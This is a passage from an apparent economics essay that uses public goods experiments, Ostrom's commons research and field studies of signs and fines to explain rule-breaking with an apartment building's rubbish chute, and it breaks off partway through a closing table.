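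Ostrom describes an experiment in which Colombian villagers played a game about harvesting a forest. In five villages, people could discuss how much time to spend harvesting. In five others, the experimenters imposed the ideal limit but enforced it weakly, with a one-in-16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding the limit. The villagers under this rule harvested more than those who could talk and had no rule.

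### What lasting commons have in common

Ostrom began her fieldwork from the observation that many communities had looked after shared resources for generations, although Hardin had argued that users would ruin them. She and her colleagues screened over 500 case studies and found enough detail to compare 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Of the 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well, a larger share than among government-run systems. Some communities failed, and a quarter of the fishing groups had no organisation.

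The researchers found no community that used a grim trigger. Communities whose commons last usually punish a first offence lightly and repeated offences more severely, which makes sense where honest mistakes are common.

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) looked for what long-lasting systems for managing shared resources had in common. She found no specific rule that worked everywhere, so she identified broader patterns, which she called design principles. A later review of more than 100 studies found that about two thirds supported them. The table compares an updated version of her list with a typical apartment block.

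| Design principle | Apartment block |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and who may use it | Mostly present, though movers and contractors use the chute too |
| Rules that suit local conditions, and costs in proportion to benefits | Partly: the rules suit the shaft, but careful and careless households pay the same |
| Users help to make the rules | Present in many co-ops, often missing for tenants |
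| Users, or people answerable to them, monitor the resource and its users | Everyone notices a blockage, but hardly anyone sees who caused it |
| Penalties that start low and increase | Sometimes on paper, as at NYCHA, but useless without a culprit |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Varies with the board or landlord |
| Authorities respect the users' right to make rules | Stronger for owners than for tenants, and limited by leases and courts |
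| Larger systems organised in layers | Possible where floors or blocks have their own representatives |

The most serious gap is in monitoring. Ostrom cites a study of 178 groups of forest users in which closer monitoring was associated with denser forests, whether or not the group was formally organised. Farmers who share a canal, unlike neighbours who share a chute, can often see who is breaking the rules.

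She also found "substantial support" for the pessimistic models' prediction of overuse where people do not know one another, cannot communicate effectively and so cannot develop agreements. A large rental block with high turnover comes close to that description, unlike a small co-op whose members meet every month. But even the co-op's members have less reason than farmers to spend time making rules, because a farmer without water loses a harvest, while a resident with a blocked chute only has to take the rubbish down in the lift.

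## Why some people comply anyway, and why compliance tends to decline

Repeated contact can give selfish people a reason to comply, but it doesn't explain why people cooperate with strangers in a game they play only once. In public goods games without punishment, most players put something into the common fund and usually contribute less over repeated rounds, but the standard model predicts neither pattern.

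### Half at first, then less

*Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993), a survey of the early experiments, put typical contributions in one-off games at 40 to 60 per cent of the amount that would be best for the group. The table shows how contributions changed in two of the experiments it reviewed, one by Isaac, Walker and Thomas and one by James Andreoni.

| Game | Share contributed in round 1 | Share contributed in round 10 |
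|---|---|---|
| Marginal per capita return of 0.30 | 43% | 17% |
| Marginal per capita return of 0.75 | 60% | 57% |
| Return of 0.50, same group throughout | 48% | 12% |
| Return of 0.50, new group each round | 51% | 24% |

Contributions fell steeply when the return was low but hardly fell when it was 0.75. The chute's return is 0.12, and contributions fell by more than half in the 40-player German game with that return.

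Andreoni's players contributed more when their groups changed every round, which suggests that they were not just trying to earn their partners' goodwill. Most later evidence shows the opposite pattern. *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 711 groups, found that contributions were higher in stable groups, and also when players could communicate or the return was higher. Concern for the future therefore explains some contributions, but not all of them, because players in Andreoni's changing groups also began by giving about half.

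### People who comply if others do

Many people seem willing to contribute if others do, which economists call conditional cooperation. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) measured this directly with 44 students in Zurich. The students played once, in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each group member.

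Each student first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each whole-number average the other three might give, from 0 to 20 tokens. This is called the strategy method. A die roll then selected one member of each group, whose contribution came from the table, while the other three made their ordinary contributions. Any entry in the table could therefore cost the student real money.

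A selfish player should enter 21 zeros. Nobody would play again, so players had no reason to reward others' contributions in the hope of later favours. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) used the same method with 140 students in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*.

| Type | What they do as others contribute more | 2001 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | Contribute more | 50% | 55% |
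| Free-riders | Contribute nothing | 30% | 23% |
| Hump-shaped contributors | Contribute more up to a point, then less | 14% | 12% |
| Others | No clear pattern, or a fixed amount | 7% | 10% |

Replications support the broad pattern. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and classified 61 per cent of people as conditional cooperators and 19 per cent as free-riders. FORRT's record of replication attempts, *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, lists a replication in Russia that found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of other types.

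Most conditional cooperators do not fully match what others give. Only four of the 22 in the first experiment did so exactly, and only 12 per cent of all the entries in the conditional cooperators' tables were above the others' average. This bias alone can make contributions fall. In the 2009 experiment, the average table was roughly

own contribution = 0.96 + 0.425 × others' average contribution.

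If everyone followed this rule and expected the others to repeat their last contribution, the average contribution would fall from 8 tokens to 4.4 in the next round, then 2.8, then 2.1. This would happen even if nobody became more selfish, because each person gives somewhat less than they expect from others, sees that the others have done the same, and lowers their expectations.

Actual contributions fell more slowly, by about 0.64 tokens a round. Fischbacher and Gächter asked players how much they expected the others to contribute and found that expectations changed gradually. Each new expectation was about 0.57 times the old one plus 0.42 times what the others had just given. In their simulations, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens if players matched their expectations exactly, but declined much as they had in the laboratory if players partly followed their own tables. Replacing all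 the players with identical average ones made little difference until the last few rounds. Free-riders therefore speed up the decline, but it can happen without them.

### Disliking inequality

Conditional cooperation describes what people do without saying why. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people care about their own money but also dislike unequal outcomes. In their model, player i's utility is

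Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where xᵢ is the player's own payoff, xⱼ is another player's, and each sum covers all N − 1 other players. The number α measures how much the player dislikes being behind others, and β how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is less than 1 and no larger than α.

Contributing a token costs a player 1 − m, where m is the marginal per capita return. It also reduces the player's lead over each of the others by one token, which is worth at most β. A player therefore contributes nothing, whatever the others do, if

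m + β < 1.

For the chute, m is 0.12, so residents will comply only if their β is at least 0.88. A resident who forces a box down while everyone else complies gains $4.40 but ends up $5 ahead of every neighbour. To deter the resident, the discomfort of being ahead has to outweigh the gain. In Fehr and Schmidt's rough estimates, nobody's β is above 0.6. Someone with a β of 0.6 would comply in a building of fewer than 30 households if everybody else did, but not in a building of 100.

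The model also shows how a few people can undermine cooperation. If six of the 100 households have a β below 0.88, universal misuse is the only equilibrium, however strongly the other 94 dislike being ahead. Households that comply fall $5 behind each of the six, and they could avoid this and save effort by misusing the resource too.

The model explains less well how much people contribute. In the German experiments, groups of 100 with a return of 0.02 contributed 13 per cent of their money, although under the model only people with a β of at least 0.98 would contribute anything. The model also predicts that a player whose three partners have all given the same amount will either match them or give nothing, but most conditional cooperators in Zurich gave something in between. Because the model describes an equilibrium, it can explain a decline in contributions only if players start with mistaken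 expectations and learn from experience.

### Warm glow and duty

Some people may comply because doing so feels good, a satisfaction Andreoni called a warm glow. The glow comes from carrying the box down oneself, whereas an altruist, who cares how others fare, would be just as pleased if somebody else did it. In the running example, a resident with no other motive complies if the glow is worth more than $4.40.

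In *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, Palfrey and Prisbrey tried to separate warm glow from altruism by repeatedly changing how much a player would earn by keeping a token. If people contribute even when keeping the token would earn them slightly more, the difference shows how much they value contributing. Palfrey and Prisbrey found that warm glow varied between people and was small on average, and they found no sign of altruism.

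Neither motive depends on what other people do, so neither explains why contributions fall over time. Someone who gave only for the warm glow would enter the same positive amount throughout the Zurich table. One of the 44 students did this, entering one token each time.

A sense of duty may affect compliance more in a building with a chute than in an experiment. The Bavarian church members who paid exactly what they owed seemed to be following a rule, and the building also has a rule about boxes. The usual public goods game has no rule about how much to contribute, so it may miss people who would comply because they think they ought to.

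### Do the players understand the game?

Another explanation is that many players contribute by mistake. A selfish player would aim to contribute nothing, and contributions can't go below zero, so any mistake such a player makes looks like generosity.

Ledyard describes an experiment in which Saijo and Yamaguchi gave some players a brief table of payoffs and others a detailed one. In half of the games, each unit a player contributed returned more than one unit to that player, so contributing everything was best for both the player and the group.

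| Marginal per capita return | Average contribution with brief table | Average contribution with detailed table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% | 18% |
| 1.4 | 50% | 72% |

With the detailed table, players came closer to the selfish choice in both games. Misunderstanding explains both results more simply than kindness in the first game and spite in the second. If the 35 per cent in the first game was kindness, the 50 per cent that players held back in the second must have been spite, since it cost them money and hurt everyone else. In another experiment, Andreoni set the payoffs so that a selfish player would contribute three of seven tokens and the group would do best if everyone contributed six. Players contributed an average of 2.84 tokens.

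In 1995 Andreoni tried to measure how much of what players usually contribute is given by mistake. He paid some players according to how their earnings ranked within the group, so contributing could only lower their rank and could not make the group richer. He compared them with players in ordinary games and concluded that about half of the people who cooperated were confused, while the rest understood that free-riding paid and cooperated anyway. He attributed the decline in contributions to "frustrated attempts at kindness, rather than learning the free-riding incentives", as quoted by Fischbacher and Gächter.

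In a 2002 experiment, Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban told some players that the other members of their group were computers, which gain nothing from a contribution. These players still contributed about half as much as those with human partners.

#### Playing with computers

The main evidence against conditional cooperation now comes from experiments in which people play with computer partners. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* describes two such studies that used the Zurich method, one by Ferraro and Vossler and the other by Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West. About 50 per cent of players still looked like conditional cooperators, even though they had answered control questions about the rules. In the second study, conditional cooperators were more likely than free-riders to misunderstand the game.

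In *The strategy method conflates confusion with conditional cooperation in public goods games*, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin had 845 people fill in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers. Sixty-nine per cent cooperated conditionally with the computers, while only 7 per cent cooperated conditionally with humans but did not cooperate with computers. Uncertain players may raise their own contributions simply because the table lists others' contributions in rising order. Repeating the Zurich experiment does not settle whether players are confused, because a replication would encourage the same mistake.

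On this view, contributions decline because players learn that they earn more by keeping their tokens. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, compared 237 published games and found that contributions fell faster in games where a player's own choice had more influence on their earnings. Learning would produce this pattern, since the cost of contributing is easier to notice in such games. In an experiment with 616 participants, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated information about a player's own earnings from information about others' contributions, which most experiments show together. They concluded that learning from earnings mattered more.

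#### The replies

Contributions recovered when Andreoni unexpectedly restarted a game, although players who were only learning should not have forgotten what they had learned. Fischbacher and Gächter consider the recovery inconsistent with pure learning, and Kurzban (2001) also concluded that learning alone does not explain the decline. However, *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas* attributes the recovery to self-interest combined with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. A player who wrongly thinks that contributing can be profitable if others also contribute has a selfish reason to try again.

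In 2024 Wang and colleagues required players to answer every question in a quiz correctly before starting. They classified only 2.5 to 4 per cent as confused and concluded that confusion could not explain cooperation. Two replies disputed this. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that in one of the experiments, 74 per cent of the players who had passed the quiz gave a wrong answer to the comprehension question that Burton-Chellew and colleagues had used. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that the experiment could not show that the better quiz had reduced confusion, because it had no comparison group that received the usual, shorter instructions.

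Changing the payoffs provides a better argument for conditional cooperation. Most people who match others' contributions one for one stop when matching no longer benefits the group. Someone who was just copying the numbers in the table would have no reason to stop.

The Zurich method therefore probably overstates how many people are conditional cooperators, though some people who understand the game do want to match others. This confusion matters less for a chute than for the experiments. Players may wrongly believe that contributing tokens will make them richer, but residents know that carrying a box downstairs is more work than dropping it into the chute. They are more likely to wrongly think the box will fit. If players contribute largely because they misunderstand the payoffs, laboratory results are a poor reason to expect half of a building's residents to comply.

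### A building of mixed types

Suppose ten of the building's 100 households always force their boxes down and ten always carry them. The other 80 are conditional cooperators, who comply at whatever rate they expect from the whole building. Each household has one awkward box a month. At first the 80 expect 90 per cent compliance. The manager posts the actual rate at the end of each month, and they move their expectation 40 per cent of the way towards it, roughly the speed that Fischbacher and Gächter estimated.

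In the first month, 72 of the 80 conditional cooperators comply, along with the ten people who always do, for a total of 82. This is fewer than the 90 the conditional cooperators had expected, so they lower their expectation to 86.8 per cent. In the second month about 69 of them comply, and total compliance falls to 79. This is again fewer than they expected, so compliance continues to decline.

The table compares this building with three others. All four have ten households that always comply, and conditional cooperators make up the rest.

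| Persistent misusers | How conditional cooperators respond | Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Match what they expect | 91% | 93% | 94% | 96% | 100% |
| Ten | Match what they expect | 82% | 71% | 63% | 55% | 50% |
| None | Comply at 90% of the rate they expect | 83% | 73% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Ten | Comply at 90% of the rate they expect | 75% | 57% | 46% | 38% | 36% |

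After two years in the building with ten persistent misusers and exact matching, there are about 45 misuses a month. The persistent misusers commit ten of them, and the other 35 come from households that would comply if they expected everyone else to. Each household's share of the repair costs has risen from about $11 a month to $27.

With exact matching, compliance eventually settles at

d/(d + m),

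where d is now the number of households that always comply and m is the number that never do. The conditional cooperators have no effect on this figure because they only copy the average, however many of them there are. If five of the ten persistent misusers started to comply every month, compliance would eventually reach 15/20, or 75 per cent, instead of 50. A building with even one persistent misuser and nobody who always complies would eventually have no compliance at all, although with 99 conditional cooperators this would take many years.

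The third row shows that compliance can also decline without any persistent misusers, because everyone does slightly less than they expect others to do. In a building where this happens, the board will not find a small group responsible for the decline.

Residents rarely get an accurate monthly figure for compliance. They notice when the chute is blocked, but they don't see the boxes their neighbours carry downstairs. Even in a building with 91 per cent compliance, nine boxes a month go down the chute, and residents who keep finding it blocked may conclude that hardly anyone follows the rule. Their expectations, and then their compliance, would fall faster than in the table.

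The gradual decline also depends on how conditional cooperators respond. Suppose instead that each of the 80 complies if they expect at least 80 per cent compliance, and otherwise misuses the chute. Compliance is then stable at 90 per cent, but if a few bad months bring expectations below 80 per cent, it drops to 10 per cent and stays there. Two buildings with identical residents could therefore have very different compliance rates.

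In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) report on public goods games in 134 Honduran villages. Groups of five played ten rounds, and each player could contribute up to 12 lempiras a round. Some groups settled into lasting high cooperation and others into lasting low cooperation, so an average that falls over time can hide groups that keep cooperating. *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (2026) argues that people who always cooperate can coexist stably with "hump-shaped" contributors, who give more as others give more, but only up to a point, after which they give less.

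### Is this still rational choice?

Conditional cooperation, dislike of inequality, warm glow and duty are compatible with rational choice in the broad sense. Residents choose the action that best serves their goals, given what they expect from others, but their goals include more than money and effort. In a 2002 experiment on dividing money, Andreoni and John Miller found that almost all participants made choices consistent enough to fit some fixed set of preferences, although many gave money away.

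The theory risks becoming empty, because an economist can always say that a resident who carries a box down must have wanted to. The explanation is informative only if there is evidence of the preference other than the behaviour itself. Fischbacher and Gächter therefore measured preferences in one game and compared them with contributions in another. The measured preferences helped to predict contributions, but only modestly. Among people who expected the same from others, a player whose table implied one more token contributed about a quarter of a token more. The simulations that tracked the decline so closely are weaker evidence than they seem, because they used weights estimated from the same contributions.

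Confusion departs more seriously from rational choice, because confused players fail to do what is best by their own standards. But it is also the explanation that best fits the standard prediction in the long run, because players who learn from their mistakes end up free-riding.

Under all of these accounts, the expected penalty is still zero for a resident who knows that nobody collects the fine, but the value of enforcing the rule changes. If everybody is selfish, making ten households comply prevents ten misuses a month. In the mixed building with exact matching, making the ten persistent misusers comply would eventually raise compliance from 50 to 100 per cent. That would prevent 50 misuses a month, 40 of them by households that the board never had to fine.

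## What a sign can do without a penalty behind it

Once residents know that nobody collects the fine, the threat on the sign adds nothing to the expected penalty. The sign can still matter if residents care about more than their own money and effort. Suppose a resident would pay w dollars to avoid knowingly breaking the building's rule. That resident carries the box downstairs if

p × F + w > b − c/N.

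In the running example the right-hand side is $4.40, so when p is zero, w has to exceed $4.40 on its own. A sign can raise w by reminding residents of a duty or by changing what they think their neighbours do. It can also lower b, the effort that misuse saves, by pointing to an easier way to get rid of a box. But a sign can also reduce w, and then the building would be better off without one.

### Telling residents something they don't know

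Some misuse is a mistake, and a line on a sign explaining that folded cartons spring open inside the shaft may be enough to prevent it. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2011), in *The reversal effect of prohibition signs*, distinguish signs that introduce a rule from signs that repeat one everybody knows. Drivers may not know they shouldn't park somewhere until a "no parking" sign goes up. In Bavaria, the church reduced underpayment of its tax just by shortening its letter and moving the rule to the front page.

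A sign can lower b by telling residents about alternatives. Suppose a resident thinks the nearest place for a large box is a recycling centre, and a sign tells them about a container in the basement that takes $2 worth of effort to reach. The gain from misuse drops from $4.40 to $1.40. A purely selfish resident still forces the box down, but anyone with a w above $1.40 now complies.

*A slice of hygiene* (2017) compared sign wordings in four Warsaw supermarkets, where customers often ignored a rule to handle loose bread through a plastic bag. Every sign included the request to use a bag. Some added a reason (fewer germs and fresher bread), some a consequence (bread touched by hand counted as bought), some both, and some only neutral text about the shelves. Security cameras recorded 1,440 customers. The article reports the effects as odds ratios, which convert to roughly these percentages.

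| Sign at the bread shelf | Customers who used the bag |
|---|---|
| No sign | 20% |
| Request only | 29% |
| Request and reason | 40% |
| Request and consequence | 40% |
| Request, reason and consequence | 52% |

Signs that gave a reason worked as well as signs that threatened a penalty, and signs that did both worked better than either alone. Phrasing the request as an instruction instead of a prohibition may have helped slightly, but that difference could be due to chance.

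The design leaves some doubt about the exact effect sizes, because the researchers recorded customers without signs on the first day and each supermarket then displayed only two of the eight signs, each for a single day. Nor can the trial show whether customers would still have obeyed after a month. The consequence was easier to believe than a fine for jamming a chute, because a shop can insist on payment while the customer is still there. The reason is likely to carry over better to a chute room, since it doesn't depend on anyone watching.

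Reiter and Samuel (1980), in *Littering as a Function of Prior Litter and the Presence or Absence*, expected a sign mentioning a $10 fine to work less well than one with the slogan "Pitch In" because a threat can irritate people. But *A slice of hygiene* cites their study as finding that signs mentioning sanctions reduced littering in parking lots. Evidently, the irritation doesn't always outweigh any benefit of the threat.

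### Stating a duty

Most residents already know that a box doesn't belong in the chute, so for them the sign mainly restates an obligation. Galbiati and Vertova (2007), in *Behavioural Effects of Obligations*, tested whether an obligation has any effect of its own by changing what a rule required while keeping the incentives the same.

In Siena, 108 students played a public goods game once, in groups of six. Each had 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.3 tokens to each member of the group. The experimenters required a minimum contribution of 0, 4 or 16 tokens, but players could still give any amount. Each player had a one in 12 chance of being checked. A checked player was fined 1.2 tokens for each token below the minimum or rewarded 1.2 tokens for each token above it. Contributing a token therefore cost a player 0.6 tokens on average, whatever the minimum was, so a selfish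 player would always contribute nothing.

| Required minimum | Average contribution | What players expected others to give | What players would give, averaged over all possible contributions by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 8.30 | 9.44 | 7.81 |
| 4 tokens | 9.36 | 8.69 | 10.31 |
| 16 tokens | 15.05 | 14.67 | 12.62 |

The high minimum raised contributions by over 80 per cent without lowering the cost of contributing. This was partly because players expected more from one another, which matters to conditional cooperators. But the figures in the last column, which hold the others' contributions fixed, also rise with the minimum, so the obligation seems to have made people more willing to contribute as well. The low minimum had no detectable effect on actual contributions, perhaps because most people were already giving more than 4 tokens.

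Galbiati and Vertova ran only one session for each minimum, with 36 students per session. Some of the effect may also come from confusion, since a player who doesn't understand the payoffs could take "16" as a hint about the right answer.

The effect of a stated duty also wears off. *Obligations and cooperative behaviour in public good games* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2008) reports that in a repeated game, a stated minimum contribution changed how much people contributed and how fast contributions fell, but could not sustain them. When the experimenters unexpectedly raised the minimum, contributions recovered for a while. Lowering it did not change the downward trend. A board that posts a stricter rule might similarly see compliance improve for a few weeks and wrongly conclude that it has solved the problem.

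### Imposed rules and rules people vote for

In Siena the experimenters imposed the rule. In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyran and Feld (2002) compared imposed rules with rules that players adopted themselves. Their 102 students in St. Gallen played one-off public goods games in groups of three. Each player had 20 points, and every point contributed returned 0.5 points to each member of the group. The rule required everyone to contribute all 20 points, and a player who gave less paid a fine.

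Contributing nothing saved a player 10 points, so a fine of 14 points was enough to deter a selfish player but a fine of 4 was not. The experimenters always collected the small fine, so it was a somewhat stronger threat than a sign with no penalty behind it. For the chute, the equivalent of the small fine would be a $1.76 charge for every misuse. The experimenters imposed the fine in some games and let the group vote on it in others.

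| Fine | Share of points contributed when the experimenters decided | Share contributed when the group voted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 22% after rejecting the small fine, 15% after rejecting the large one |
| 4 points | 38% | 64% |
| 14 points | 93% | 96% |

The small fine achieved little when it was imposed, and its apparent benefit of 8 percentage points could be due to chance. The same fine was much more effective in groups that had voted for it. Tyran and Feld (2006) reach the same conclusion in the published article, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent*.

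When a group adopted the small fine, members who had voted against it contributed 68 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for those who had voted in favour. Both kinds of voter contributed far less when their group rejected the fine. These results count against the explanation that cooperative people vote for fines and would have contributed anyway.

Tyran and Feld instead think that players treated a vote for the rule as a promise to follow it. Players expected the other two to contribute about 25 per cent if neither had voted for a fine, and about 95 per cent if both had. If they are right, a show of hands for a rule without a fine might have worked as well, but the experiment did not include such a vote.

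A board could use the result by asking residents to adopt the chute rule at a meeting and printing the vote on the sign. The effect would probably be weaker than in the laboratory, where a player in a group of three knew the intentions of a large part of the group. After a vote of 18 to 2 at a poorly attended meeting, residents still wouldn't know what the other 80 households intend. Calling a vote is also risky, because if residents reject the rule, they learn how little support it has.

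It is unclear why an imposed obligation worked in Siena but hardly at all in St. Gallen. The St. Gallen rule was harsher in one respect, since a player who gave 19 points paid the same fine as one who gave nothing. The Siena rule also rewarded people for exceeding the minimum. Other laboratory evidence mildly supports weak penalties. *Laws and Norms* studied people whose choices could impose losses on strangers, and found that rules making them liable for the harm strengthened considerate behaviour. Some of those rules were enforced too weakly to deter a selfish person.

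A rule with a small penalty may also affect how neighbours treat one another. Kube and Traxler (2010), in *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement*, found that official penalties partly displaced the penalties players imposed on each other, but players complied more overall and spent less on enforcement. In a building, a fine that nobody collects could displace informal enforcement without bringing those benefits, if residents stop speaking to their neighbours about boxes because they assume the board is handling it.

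### Showing what other people do

A sign can also draw attention to what other people are doing. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms (what people commonly do) from injunctive norms (what people approve or disapprove of). It argued that each kind of norm affects behaviour mainly when people are paying attention to it. In a chute room full of dumped bags, the sign signals disapproval of dumping, but the bags on the floor show that dumping is common.

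The researchers tested their theory in a hospital parking garage, where they left a handbill on each windscreen and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. They switched the garage between littered and clean in two-hour blocks. In half the cases, an assistant walking past dropped a handbill, which drew the visitor's attention to the floor.

| Parking garage | Visitors who littered after the assistant walked past | Visitors who littered after the assistant dropped a handbill |
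|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14% | 6% |
| Littered | 32% | 54% |

People littered more where others had littered, and the difference was larger when the assistant's littering had drawn their attention to the floor. In the clean garage, seeing the assistant litter even seemed to make people litter less, although a drop from 14 to 6 per cent could be due to chance in a sample of this size. Cialdini and colleagues found a similar pattern on a path in an amusement park, where 18 per cent of visitors littered when the path was clean, 10 per cent when one handbill lay on it, and about 40 per cent when there were 16.

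A 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues had mixed results. According to FORRT's *A focus theory of normative conduct*, people again littered less in clean places, but the effect of a single piece of litter was the opposite of the original finding. FORRT's *Social Norms* adds that even one piece can lead people to break the rule. The lesson for a building is to remove the first abandoned bag quickly rather than leave it as a reminder of how tidy the room otherwise is.

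#### A sign beside the evidence that people ignore it

Keizer and colleagues added signs to this kind of experiment. They hung flyers on the handlebars of bicycles parked in a Groningen alley that had no bins, and counted how many cyclists took the flyer away instead of dropping it or hanging it on another bicycle. They varied whether the alley had litter or graffiti in it, and whether a prohibition sign hung on the wall.

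| State of the alley and type of sign | Cyclists who did not litter, without the sign | Cyclists who did not litter, with the sign |
|---|---|---|
| No litter, sign against littering | 53% | 61% |
| Litter, sign against littering | 39% | 30% |
| No graffiti, sign against graffiti | 53% | 68% |
| Graffiti, sign against graffiti | 37% | 28% |

With a sign, more people behaved well in the clean alley, but fewer did in the alley with visible violations. Keizer and colleagues argue that a sign makes people think about the rule and therefore notice whether others respect it. The graffiti results suggest that seeing one rule broken can also make people more likely to break another. In an experiment the same researchers had published in 2008, people who could see others ignoring a "no parking" sign were more likely to ignore a ban on trespassing.

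The harmful effect is less certain than these percentages suggest. In both the litter and graffiti experiments, the first comparison, with about 75 cyclists per condition, was not statistically significant. The researchers then roughly doubled their samples and got significant results, but only with a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. Collecting more data after an inconclusive result also makes a false positive more likely, and the researchers did not assign cyclists to conditions at random. There is stronger evidence that a sign's effect depends on its surroundings. Compliance was 15 percentage points higher with the anti-graffiti sign than without it when the walls were clean, but 9 points lower when they were sprayed.

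Keizer and colleagues advise authorities not to put up prohibition signs where nobody enforces the rules. This goes beyond their evidence, because they varied the litter, the graffiti and the signs, but not the enforcement. A spotless chute room with an unenforced sign is more like the clean alley, where signs did no harm. But unenforced signs and litter often occur together, since a board usually puts up a sign after people have started leaving bags on the floor.

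#### What to say about the neighbours

A sign that reads "too many residents are blocking the chute" tells residents about misuse they would not see in a tidy chute room. *A slice of hygiene* describes a study of hikers in which a sign about how people commonly behaved increased walking off the trail, while a sign about how they ought to behave reduced it.

A board might do better to publicise compliance, but only if residents have been underestimating it. In Austria, telling households that most others paid their licence fees helped only where people believed evasion was common. In the earlier example with ten persistent misusers, an accurate figure of 82 per cent discouraged conditional cooperators who had expected 90, but it would have encouraged them if they had expected 60.

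Residents may find a neighbour's visible effort more convincing than a number. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2013), in *The Importance of Demonstratively Restoring Order*, report that clear evidence of other people's respect for norms encouraged good behaviour most, and more than order alone. That respect shows only when someone is putting a violation right. The University of Groningen's *Litter on the streets encourages stealing, street cleaners promote helpfulness* (2010) quotes Keizer's advice to show people "demonstrating the desired behaviour" rather than breaking the rule. A caretaker who clears the chute room at six in the evening, when residents are coming home, may therefore influence them more than one who clears it at dawn.

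### Turning a duty into a price

A threatened fine could also weaken people's existing reasons for complying. In 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that parents at Israeli day-care centres collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine for lateness. A common interpretation is that parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, but came to see the fine as the price of extra childcare.

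The day-care centres charged their fines, so the study doesn't show what happens when nobody pays. In the formula above, a fine that people see as a price reduces w, but collecting it adds p × F. Suppose a resident has a w of $6 and therefore carries boxes downstairs. If the $200 sign makes misuse look like something one can pay for, and w drops to $3, the board has to collect the fine more than 0.7 per cent of the time to keep the resident doing so. If it never collects, nothing offsets the drop in w. A fine of $200 is too large to look like a charge for disposing of cardboard, but residents might see NYCHA's $15 fine that way.

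#### When a donation turned out to be a tax

Boyer, Dwenger and Rincke (2016), in *Do Norms on Contribution Behavior Affect Intrinsic Motivation?*, came closer to testing an obligation with no penalty. They worked with a Catholic church district in Bavaria. For decades, the district had collected a local levy as a donation, although it was legally a tax of up to €15. Nobody checked what members owed, and those who paid nothing faced no consequences.

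The researchers randomly assigned almost 40,000 members to different letters. One described the levy as a donation and mentioned the €15. Another called it a compulsory tax. A third said that the levy was compulsory by law, but that the church would not treat it as such and would let each member choose the amount. This last letter resembles a sign on which the board admits that it doesn't enforce the rule. The table compares the two tax letters with the donation letter.

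| Member's payments in the previous eight years | Effect of calling the levy compulsory | Effect of calling it compulsory but not enforcing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 percentage points more likely to pay | No detectable change |
| Occasional | No detectable change | Up to 5.6 percentage points less likely to pay |
| Regular | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Among the least regular payers, the unenforced obligation reduced the chance of paying by 19 per cent and the average amount by over 40 per cent. Boyer and colleagues think both tax letters weakened these members' wish to give, but the letter presenting the tax as binding also gave them a reason to comply. Regular payers had a strong enough motive to ignore the wording.

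These effects largely cancelled out, so the average effect across all members was small and not statistically significant. Among previous payers, the difference between the two tax letters was also uncertain. When everyone received the donation letter the next year, most of the effects shrank and were no longer significant.

This result need not conflict with the Protestant tax experiment described earlier, in which people who paid in full kept paying after the church told them that it did not check. The Protestants had always known that they were paying a tax, whereas the Catholics had thought they were giving voluntarily. A sign is therefore most likely to displace goodwill in a building where residents have been carrying boxes down as a courtesy and then learn that they were required to, but in most buildings everyone already knows the rule.

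#### How common is displacement?

Boyer and colleagues list several studies that found incentives displacing people's own motives, including the one on day-care centres. They also list three from 2012 to 2014 that concluded the effect was minor. Audit threats caused no detectable displacement in the Protestant experiment. *How laws affect behavior* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2014) reports later public goods games in which stated obligations had a sizeable effect even without incentives. Adding incentives too weak to change a selfish player's choice strengthened cooperation, a result Galbiati and Vertova contrast with studies in which incentives crowd cooperation out.

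Displacement can therefore happen, but it is not the normal result of announcing a rule or a penalty. It seems to require both people who comply out of fairly weak goodwill and a message that changes how they see the act. Such people may be a minority. Only 17 per cent of the Catholic members had paid the levy at all in the previous eight years, and many of those paid regularly.

People can also misread a threat in a simpler way, without any weakening of their sense of duty. *Trying to Keep the Garden Well*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a threat to remove furniture that people took as an offer of free disposal. Removal is a punishment only for people who want to keep their furniture. Someone with an unwanted sofa who reads that the management will take away anything left in the hall can leave it there and save the cost of a van.

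### When to put up a threatening sign

A sign that threatens a fine can help, do nothing or backfire, depending on what residents already know and what they see around them. The table shows how the evidence applies to a board that cannot find out who misused the chute.

| Situation in the building | Likely effect of the sign | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Residents don't know the rule, or don't know that cartons jam | Helps, mainly through the explanation | Fairly good |
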